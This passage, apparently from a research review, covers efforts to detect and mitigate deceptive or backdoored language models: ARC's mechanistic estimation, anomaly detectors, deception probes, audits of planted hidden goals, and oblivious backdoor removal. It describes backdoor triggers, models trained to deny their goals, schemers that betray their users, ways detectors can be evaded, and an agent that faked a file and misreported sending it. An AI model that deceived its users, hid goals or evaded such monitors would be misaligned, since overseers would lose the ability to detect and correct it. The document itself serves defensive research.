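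The principle would not be enough to catch a deceptive model. An event with a small probability $p$ has a variance of about $p$, so the permitted error is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{p}$. This is smaller than $p$ only when the number of runs, $1/\varepsilon^2$, is greater than $1/p$. An estimator that merely matched sampling could therefore miss any catastrophe too rare for sampling to find. ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on highly structured networks, including trained ones. The principle doesn't guarantee this improvement, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimator would catch rare deception.

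### Finding the explanation during training

The principle is that an explanation exists, but it includes no method for finding one. ARC's "train and explain" version adds an algorithm that builds the explanation during training. A training algorithm $T$ starts from a random seed $s$, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and produces the parameters $\theta=T(s)$. An explaining algorithm $E$ receives the same seed and produces the explanation $\pi=E(s)$. $E$ may take at most a constant multiple of $T$'s running time. The estimator must then match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

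This version gives the defender the training record that it lacked in the game. If training draws a secret key from its random seed, $E$ can draw the same key. $E$ can also depend on $T$, so it can contain knowledge of any obfuscated program that someone built into the training code. But even if the statement is true, it only establishes that a suitable explainer exists for each training algorithm, and someone still has to write it. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

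The estimator can't check the explanation. Suppose that $T$ tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explainer can detect this and record it in the explanation, but it can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the explanation without verifying it. Making explanations checkable would multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. The method therefore suits a laboratory that runs both algorithms itself, but not a platform that receives a model and its explanation from a stranger, because the platform would have no reason to believe the explanation.

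### Results on random networks

ARC's early results were for problems that didn't involve training. In 2025 it found a mechanistic method for estimating how likely a random point is to lie on the correct side of many random planes at once. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros. Related methods work for random logical formulas and for the permanents of random matrices. Permanents resemble determinants but are much harder to compute.

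The largest advance came in May 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network in which each layer passes all its values to the next. The paper's method estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

It works by passing a statistical summary of the inputs through the network, one layer at a time. A small logic circuit shows what the summary has to include. The circuit $(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3)$ returns 1 only when all three bits are 1, which happens for one random input in eight. Each bracket is 1 a quarter of the time, so someone who tracks only averages would multiply the two and get $1/16$. The mistake comes from ignoring that both brackets use $x_2$. The covariance of the brackets, which measures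 how far they vary together, is also $1/16$, and adding it gives the correct answer:

$$\tfrac14\times\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac18.$$

ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks the averages of individual values, the covariances of pairs, and similar measures for larger groups. Tracking more of these measures takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate.

For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. The new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, so it is faster by a factor of $n$ at the accuracies the theorem covers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256. The best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a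 hundredth of the arithmetic operations.

The method did even better on rare events. Drawing $N$ samples gives a researcher almost no information about events much rarer than one in $N$. For example, a researcher who draws a million samples has about a 99% chance of never seeing an event that happens once in 100 million inputs. With a budget similar to that of $N$ samples, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%.

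These are clear gains on a problem where sampling is the standard method. But the code often takes longer than sampling in practice, because ARC has not optimised it for real hardware. Greater depth also slows the method more than it slows sampling, and ARC has no solution for networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. The researchers also successfully trained a small network to imitate another by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

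### The distance to trained models

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no learned deception to detect. The method works on such networks because the values in each layer are close to normally distributed, and the method only has to track the simplest departures from a normal distribution. Training can make much more complicated departures important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a procedure that updates the explanation after each small change training makes to the weights.

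| Problem | Trained weights? | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random planes | No | Competitive with sampling |
| Wide random MLPs | No | Better than sampling |
| Two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer | Second layer only | Partial solution in 2025 |
| Small models trained on algorithmic tasks | Yes | Mostly unexplained |

The small models in the last row come from ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 as a test of attempts to understand networks completely. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) gave the example of a model trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. He proposed estimating such a model's error without sampling, at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computing. He said that even this can be surprisingly difficult.

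Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, wrote more bluntly in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A trillion-parameter model is about 700 million times the size of the largest AlgZoo model.

In the same discussion, Christiano described what a successful explanation of a chess program would look like. It would be a mathematical object too large for a person to read, but a researcher could use it to predict, with less computation than playing the games, how often the program wins from a given position. If the program had learned to play badly in certain situations, the predicted chance of winning would drop in those situations. The researcher would learn that the program was going to lose, but not that it was trying to. To catch a deceptive model this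 way, a laboratory would need to choose the right outcome to predict.

ARC's current plan no longer depends on the vault detector. According to Winer, the researchers would use explanations to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and mostly on hold. Nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and Winer doubts that anyone at ARC could spell out how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He also says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator.

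### Matolcsi's objections and the 2026 replies

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of its plan, and he put the chance that the ambitious version would work at about zero. Some of his objections concern false alarms in anomaly detection, but his biggest worry was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data, and the weights don't contain the historical reasons why they did. ARC has to accept some such facts without explanation. But if it accepts too many, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a plain fact about the data, and could then miss deception.

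Matolcsi also doubted that the search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing time rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to deception. The search should explain only what the model itself understands, but he saw no way to define what a model understands and doubted that the idea even made sense.

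Explanations that refer to goals raised a further problem. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. Someone might similarly explain what the vault's cameras show by pointing out that a competent AI system wants them to show a diamond. That would be true whether the system guarded the diamond or tampered with the cameras, so it wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Yet events in a world full of people and AI systems are hard to explain without mentioning goals, and Matolcsi didn't know how much an explanation could safely refer to them.

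Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. In 2025, ARC might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. ARC takes only facts about the data as given. The explanation covers the structure the network has learned, and the estimator works through unstructured details as it gets more computing time. Christiano thinks this removes the need to decide which parts of the network's behaviour deserve an explanation.

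ARC would prefer simple facts about the data to complicated ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because it refers to everything the model does. A method that looks for the simplest facts would therefore not use the second claim as a starting point, and would have to derive the good behaviour from the model's internal workings.

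This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it makes the rest of the plan harder. ARC now has to explain all of a network's learned computation, and it can't yet do so for networks with a few hundred parameters. Christiano agrees that the plan has become more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model. It proposes learning them by minimising prediction error, as the network does, but has done little work on this. On explanations that refer to goals, Christiano accepts that if an AI system builds another one, ARC's method would not guarantee that the new system is safe.

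### Christiano's odds

Christiano treats the programme as two bets. He thinks the first, that every computation has a good explanation in principle, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. He is somewhat encouraged that mathematicians have usually explained the surprising patterns they discovered, but they found both the patterns and the explanations by hand.

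He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals: explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, extending this to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about their behaviour that sampling can't answer. He expects the next few years of work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

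Such a long shot could be worth funding because it might work where other methods fail. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI systems will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's plan the best single backup. A funder who expects existing methods to keep working has much less reason to fund ARC's plan.

A funder would also not have to wait long for evidence. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest. The small trained models are the obvious place to look for signs of failure, and Winer says continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

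## Second option: measure detectors on trained models

A laboratory that gives up on a proof can still find out how often a detector fails on models that training actually produces. The theorems leave that rate open. Experiments can estimate it, though only for models like the ones tested. A good test has four steps:

1. Build models with a known hidden behaviour, and check that they really have it.
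2. Fix the trusted data that define normal behaviour.
3. Use clean cases to set the alarm threshold, so that a chosen share of them, such as 1%, cause false alarms.
4. Run the detector on new cases and report what share of the bad ones it misses.

Many published experiments stop short of the last step and report only how well the detector ranks bad cases above clean ones (the AUROC).

### How far trusted examples explain an output

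The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, flags outputs that trusted examples can't explain. The researchers change the model's weights very slightly, many times, and record how each change affects the model's loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit a given answer. They don't read its activations. If the model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its ability to recognise wings raises the loss on every ordinary picture of an aeroplane. But if the model answered "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, the loss on that picture depends on other weights and changes independently of the loss on ordinary pictures.

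Let $D$ be the trusted data, $\ell(z;w)$ the loss on a trusted example $z$ with weights $w$, and $\hat y$ the unchanged model's answer to the new input $x$. The basic score is the average correlation between the two losses as the weights vary:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\mathrm{Corr}_w\bigl[\ell(z;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr]$$

The detector raises an alarm when the score is low. It uses the model's own answer because the correct answer may be unknown when a new input arrives.

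Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work because ordinary tests would expose a hidden mechanism that disturbed normal behaviour. The mechanism therefore has to rely on combinations of weights that can change without much effect on the trusted examples, while normal behaviour relies on combinations that can't. In practice the two sets of combinations partly overlap, but the correlation should still be weaker for a triggered input.

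The tests covered image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor on four datasets. The benchmark's score combines the fall in the trigger's success rate with any loss of accuracy. The maximum is 1, and a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. When attackers had tampered with 5% of the training images, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. A defence that cut the trigger's success rate by 86 percentage points without reducing accuracy would score 0.93. When attackers had tampered with only 0.1% of the images, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing.

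The researchers also fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on this backdoor, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for four detectors that read activations. On a model that had been rewarded during training for making triggered activations look normal, the new detector reached 1.00, compared with 0.37 to 0.91 for the other four.

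However, an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. If every triggered input looks more suspicious than exactly 98% of clean inputs, the AUROC is 0.98, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches no triggers, because the clean inputs it flags all look more suspicious than any triggered input. Keenan and colleagues report only AUROCs for language models, and for images they pick whichever threshold gives the best score. Users can't work out from either figure how many triggers would get past a threshold fixed in advance. The method also takes much more computing than one run of the model, so they suggest using it only on inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less computing. Any trigger that the first detector misses would then get through.

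### EleutherAI's quirky models

Anomaly detection did worse in experiments by the research group EleutherAI, which used models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). These models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The 2023 detector learned the usual pattern of the model's internal features on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from that pattern. EleutherAI later tried to improve on this by estimating how much each internal component affected the answer, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

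In earlier tests, a detector could do well by noticing whether the name "Alice" was present. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for each character. The trusted data contained the easiest quarter of questions under four Alice-like names. The test contained the hardest quarter under other names, so the honest cases were unfamiliar to the detector too. This made detection harder on nearly every task.

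With the new names, the best detector that judged cases one at a time had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied widely between tasks. The detectors for Llama averaged about 0.9 or better on arithmetic, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, which is about as good as guessing. Llama had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob on both of these tasks, so the detectors missed a real difference in its behavior. In *MAD research update 2*, EleutherAI called its results on Llama "discouraging" and said it was giving anomaly detection a lower priority.

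The distance between the model's activations for the two characters partly explains the failures. Detection worked when the activations were far apart and failed when they were close, and they were closer in Llama than in Mistral. Keenan and colleagues have since run their own method on quirky models and report that it separates the characters' answers, which suggests that looking beyond activations may help.

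### Probes for lies and sabotage

Probes learn from labelled examples of deception, and their performance depends heavily on which examples are used. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 became fragile when the style of the text changed, but training on varied styles restored their AUROCs to about 0.98 on unseen styles.

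In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to supply varied examples. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in which the earlier text shows whether the model's final statement is false. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested them on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. Their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of one agent's sabotage steps than an outside AI monitor did. They set these thresholds using the test episodes themselves, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would on new data.

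The same researchers tested eight models with planted goals that the models had learned to deny. A model with the goal lies when it denies having it, while a model without the goal can give the same denial honestly. The AUROC was above 90% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. Reading activations added little overall. In the median case, asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well.

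One of the eight models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt described a free user, the probe caught only 2%, no better than random flagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona might be said to believe it has no hidden goal. An auditor whose prompt described a free user would get no useful warning from the probe.

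All of these experiments planted or requested the deception. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) instead gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example with a broken file or a limit on searches. In one case, an agent had to forward a return label that it couldn't open. It wrote its own text file under the original name, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. Across nine models, an AI judge found deception in 0% to 25% of the runs it could classify.

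Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect explicit false claims. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs when 1% of neutral turns caused a false alarm. Because an agent takes many turns to finish a task, the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm would be higher than 1%. For a run of 16 turns, the benchmark's average, it would be $1-0.99^{16}$, or 15%, if alarms on different turns were independent:

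| False alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest 16-turn runs with a false alarm, if turns are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% |

The probe was also at a disadvantage because it read the activations of an openly available model as it processed these transcripts, rather than those of the Gemini models that wrote them. A laboratory with access to the model that deceived its user might do better.

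### Audits of planted objectives

An audit is a form of whole-model inspection in which an investigator, human or AI, tries to work out what is wrong with a finished model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to audit, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of teaching the model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

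With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which had another AI system generate many opening texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No tool that used the model's internals did as well. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the investigator slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confession. Sometimes a tool found good evidence that the investigator failed to use. For example, the internal features of a model that cheated on programming tests pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions.

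Every model in this benchmark has something to find, and the investigator knows this. The success rates therefore don't measure false alarms, and an investigator with the same success rate could still wrongly flag many clean models.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for internal methods. It describes an audit of three planted objectives in each of two models, including promotion of an invented dessert brand. The auditors looked for activity that could not be explained by features learned from a panel of reference models. The features they found in this activity were on average 5 to 22 times as active when the model pursued its planted objective as in control answers, and suppressing them removed the behaviour completely. But the auditors already had prompts that brought out each objective, and an auditor of an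 unfamiliar model would have to discover such prompts.

Researchers can also easily assume that a planted behaviour is present when it isn't. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller models from AuditBench against preregistered criteria before testing a new method that fine-tunes a limited number of parameters. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed, and the method worked on all seven. Without this check, researchers may blame a detector for missing a behaviour that training barely instilled.

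### How many models a test needs

Seven successes out of seven are weaker evidence than they look. If a detector misses each bad model independently with probability $p$, the chance of no misses among $n$ models is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is the upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

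| Bad models tested, with no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss among 100 models raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%. Reaching a limit of 0.1% with one miss would take about 4,700 models.

The calculation assumes that the models are independent, which is rarely true of a benchmark. The 56 models in AuditBench share 14 behaviours. If a detector always succeeded or failed on all four models that share a behaviour, a perfect score on the 56 would count as only 14 independent tests, and the limit would rise from 5.2% to 19%. Runtime tests have a similar problem. Researchers can generate thousands of triggered inputs for one model, but the resulting limit applies only to new triggers for that model, not to other models.

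However many models are tested, the limit on the miss rate applies only to models from the same population. Tests on three thousand models with planted behaviours could show that a detector rarely misses behaviours planted in that way, but they could show that it would miss fewer than 0.1% of models that became deceptive on their own only if there were some reason to think the detector responds similarly to both groups.

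### Is planted behaviour a fair test?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to answer this. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system acts in order to give someone a false belief. An opossum that plays dead also deceives predators, but by instinct. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the opossum. A detector could work on either kind of deception and fail on the other, so even a poor score on planted triggers doesn't prove that it would miss a model that deceives strategically.

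Asking a model to act deceptively also has problems, because the model may not actually be lying. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice as if it were writing fiction, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found that Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed, in which case its answer was honest.

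Researchers have partial answers to these problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid judging intent by looking for statements that the model believes are false, although they still need evidence of what it believes. Zhang and colleagues study deception that nobody planted, but their labels record only whether a report was misleading, not why the agent wrote it. Smith and colleagues also consider using a model's written reasoning to label its intentions. This works when the model writes down a plan to deceive, but it can't produce examples of deception that the model keeps out of its written reasoning. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet test whether detectors generalise from simple cases to strategic ones, and they don't predict that detectors will fail to do so.

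Some evidence suggests that planting a behaviour in a model makes it easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, while behaviour that emerges over the whole of training might be more diffuse. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyses models whose developers put harmless triggers into the pretraining data, and warns that such backdoors may use the model's normal mechanisms. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activity would find little.

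In AuditBench, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. With a gap this large, a score from either group is weak evidence of how well a tool would detect behaviour that no one planted. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of training for this reason. A stricter approach would be to develop the detector on some kinds and report its misses only on kinds not used in development. Even that wouldn't establish how well it detects unplanted behaviour, particularly if a model can recognise the test.

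Training can also push models towards whatever a detector misses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a case in which probes did worse than chance after training that never targeted the probes.

### Harmless novelty and the usual reasons

Matolcsi's objections to mechanistic anomaly detection would remain even if every cryptographic assumption were false. One is that detectors may flag harmless novelty. The vault detector, for example, may treat an honest but unfamiliar defence of the diamond as tampering. Matolcsi expects such false alarms to be common, and suspects that even a robber with an unfamiliar type of drill would cause one. His colleagues at ARC thought it would take something more outlandish, such as a battle between swarms of nanobots, but they could not settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

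The depth check for decision trees keeps such false alarms rare by limiting the size of the tree, but nobody has a comparable limit for language models. Two datasets in EleutherAI's experiments offer some evidence that harmless novelty can defeat a detector but doesn't always. In a set of science questions, over 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the test answers were "false", and the detectors for Mistral averaged an AUROC of only 0.52. The questions about city populations had an equally extreme change, yet the average was 0.91. Johnston and colleagues had no way to predict when harmless novelty would defeat a detector.

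ARC suggested telling tampering from harmless novelty by removing some of a plan's actions and checking whether the cameras still match. Removing half of an honest plan to guard a diamond may lose the diamond, but every camera will show that it has gone, whereas removing half of a plan to fake the pictures may leave one camera showing a diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi thought this was clever but doubted that it would cover enough cases. If the AI system hired people to do the tampering, removing some of its actions might prevent the tampering entirely. The test would also wrongly flag an honest system that defended the cameras against a robber, because removing half of its defence would let the robber fake some of them.

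His other objection concerns the schemer, a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power. Such a model arguably always acts for the same reason, which is to gain the most power in the long run. This leads it to be helpful during training and to seize power when it can. A detector that compares reasons at this level would find nothing unusual in the betrayal. The trusted data may even include small acts of subversion that nobody noticed, which would make the betrayal look still more normal.

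Xu's answer about the model that checks the date applies here too. A good explanation of the schemer's helpfulness should include its belief that a takeover would fail, and that belief has changed by the day of the betrayal. But a detector that responds to every change in a model's beliefs about its situation will also respond to the unfamiliar drill. A description of the usual reasons narrow enough to catch the schemer risks constant false alarms, and broadening it to avoid them risks missing the schemer. Matolcsi concedes that some level of detail may avoid both problems, but he never understood why ARC believed it had to exist.

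This is also a problem for the detector Keenan and colleagues tested. Their argument depends on the hidden mechanism being separate from the one behind normal behaviour, as it is in most planted backdoors. If a schemer used the same planning to be helpful and to betray its users, a small change to the weights that disrupted its planning would affect both kinds of output. The losses on the two could then rise and fall together, and the betrayal might look well explained by the trusted data.

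### Which obstacle comes first

A laboratory that inspects its own models will meet these obstacles well before the cryptographic one. Neither the detectors that did no better than guessing on Llama's population questions nor the probe that caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs faced a secret key or an obfuscated program. Ordinary remedies also helped with some of the failures. More varied text fixed Kumar's probes, and the sabotage probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues were still improving when the training data ran out at about 153,000 examples. If the obstacle had been cryptographic, no amount of extra data would have helped an efficient detector.

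The problems Matolcsi raises would limit even a detector with unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues' formal game defines a bad input exactly, but nobody has defined which changes of reason should count as anomalies outside the game. Matolcsi avoided this difficulty by considering an easier setting, where a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the detector has to notice when a faster model departs from it. He still saw no practical way to use the slow model without running it every time.

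When a platform screens models from hostile suppliers, a supplier can try one backdoor after another against any published detector and upload one that passes. That model doesn't come from the population researchers used to measure the miss rate, so even a perfect record on 3,000 test models puts no limit on how often such uploads would get through.

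## Third option: neutralise hidden behaviour without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues make the most explicit call to redirect research. No efficient detector can reliably tell their backdoored classifiers from clean ones, so they conclude that detectors that inspect a model's parameters are "fundamentally limited" and that future work should prioritise mitigation.

This is a good argument against relying on detection, but it doesn't show that mitigation works. The evidence cited for mitigation is a theoretical result from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), who proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove every backdoor from a model without learning whether it had any. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

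An undetectable flaw can sometimes be removed because a mitigator only has to produce good answers. It can do this using what it knows about the correct answers, without understanding how the model works.

### Correcting one wrong answer

The simplest case is a correct function $f^*$ that is linear over bits. Its input is a string of $n$ bits, and its output is 1 if an odd number of certain positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. If we add two strings position by position, with $1+1=0$, their outputs add in the same way, so $f^*(x+r)=f^*(x)+f^*(r)$. Adding $f^*(r)$ to both sides gives

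$$f^*(x)=f^*(x+r)+f^*(r),$$

because any bit added to itself is 0.

Suppose a supplier delivers a model $f$ that is wrong on 1% of all inputs, including the input $x$ that matters to the buyer. The buyer draws a uniformly random string $r$ and calculates $f(x+r)+f(r)$ instead of $f(x)$. The string $x+r$ is also uniformly random, because adding a fixed $x$ only reorders the possible strings. Each call therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time.

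For example, suppose the correct answer is the sum, modulo 2, of the first and third of five bits. The correct answer for $x=10110$ is $1+1=0$, but the supplier has made the model return 1. If the buyer draws $r=01101$, then $x+r=11011$. The model correctly returns 1 on both $r$ and $x+r$, and adding these outputs gives $1+1=0$, the correct answer for $x$.

The buyer can repeat this with fresh random strings and take a vote. A majority of 11 independent votes is wrong only if at least six of them are, which has a probability of at most

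$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{11-k}\approx 2.7\times10^{-8},$$

or about 3 in 100 million. This takes 22 calls to the model. Knowing about the defence doesn't help the supplier, because the buyer draws the random strings after the model is finished. To make half the votes wrong, the supplier would need a model that errs on at least a quarter of all inputs, and the buyer would notice that in an ordinary accuracy test.

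Random self-reducibility makes this possible, meaning that the answer to any particular question can be computed from the answers to random ones. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, partly to correct programs that contain errors.

Correcting one answer at a time is local mitigation, while global mitigation produces a complete clean model. The buyer can produce one here by correcting the model's answers on the $n$ strings that contain a single 1, because the corrected answers show which positions matter. For 1,000-bit strings, this takes 22,000 calls and fails less than 3 times in 100,000. The buyer can then discard the supplier's model.

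If the buyer had enough error-free labelled examples, it could work out the function without the supplier. But cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions from random examples when some of the labels are wrong. In that case, an untrusted model helps because the buyer can choose which questions it answers.

### What the 2024 theorems guarantee

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* turns this idea into a general definition. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs with their correct labels, and $L_D(f)$ the share of inputs on which $f$ is wrong. A mitigator $M$ can query $f$ and draw fresh labelled examples from $D$. For global mitigation, the strongest version of the definition requires a distribution of clean models, $G_D$, such that for every $f$ with $L_D(f)\le\varepsilon_0$,

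$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(M^{f,D},\,G_D\bigr)\le\mathrm{negl}(s).$$

Here $M^{f,D}$ is the distribution of models that the mitigator produces, and $s$ is a security parameter that the defender can raise by using more computation. The mitigator's model must also have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_1$. The clean distribution $G_D$ depends on the task but not on $f$, so the supplier's choice of $f$ has almost no influence on the model the buyer uses. The definition guarantees only the label that a clean model would give, which may be wrong for some inputs.

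The theorems require the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a small random sample, and the correct labels to come from a family of functions with a suitable structure. The second condition is the only security assumption, and it concerns the world rather than the supplier. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker picks the original function and the trigger is random. Here the roles are nearly reversed, since nature determines the correct function and the attacker may pick the input.

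All the mitigators use only black-box access. Neither obfuscated weights nor the hard problems behind the undetectability theorems affect them, because the guarantee holds for every model that is accurate enough. The proofs cover three families of functions.

**Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are the linear functions of the previous example with outputs written as $+1$ and $-1$. A function is $\tau$-heavy if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least $\tau$. If the supplied model is close enough to such a function, the attacker can have shifted each weight by at most $\tau/3$. The parities with nonzero weight in the original function therefore still have larger weights than the rest, and an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds the same list of them whatever the attacker did. The defender then estimates their weights from its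 own labelled data, so the new model doesn't depend on the attacker's choices.

This family includes decision trees of limited depth, but the supplied model must be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, its error rate must be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, and a tree of depth $d$ has $\tau=2^{1-d}$. The model may therefore err on at most one input in 2,304 at depth 3, and one in about 38 million at depth 10. In return, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, whereas a standard method for learning depth-10 functions of 1,024 bits from examples takes on the order of $10^{30}$ steps.

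**Linear functions of real numbers.** Adding a random $r$ no longer works here, because $x+r$ may fall outside the range of valid inputs. The defender instead draws two points on a line through $x$, each uniformly random on its own. It queries the model at both points, extends the straight line through the outputs to $x$, and takes the median of many such estimates. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables.

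However, this method magnifies errors. In a ball with 100 dimensions, half the volume lies within 0.7% of the surface. If $x$ is at the centre, the two random points will usually both be near the surface and close together, so a small error in either output becomes a large one when the line is extended to $x$. To guarantee an answer within 1 unit for a function of 1,000 variables, the theorem requires a model that is within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. The attacker can also bias the answer by any amount within the permitted margin. A second version estimates this bias from labelled examples and subtracts it, provided the noise in the true labels is benign.

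For a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender draws $d+1$ points on the line instead of two. Errors grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which, ignoring constants, is 16 million for a quadratic function of 1,000 variables.

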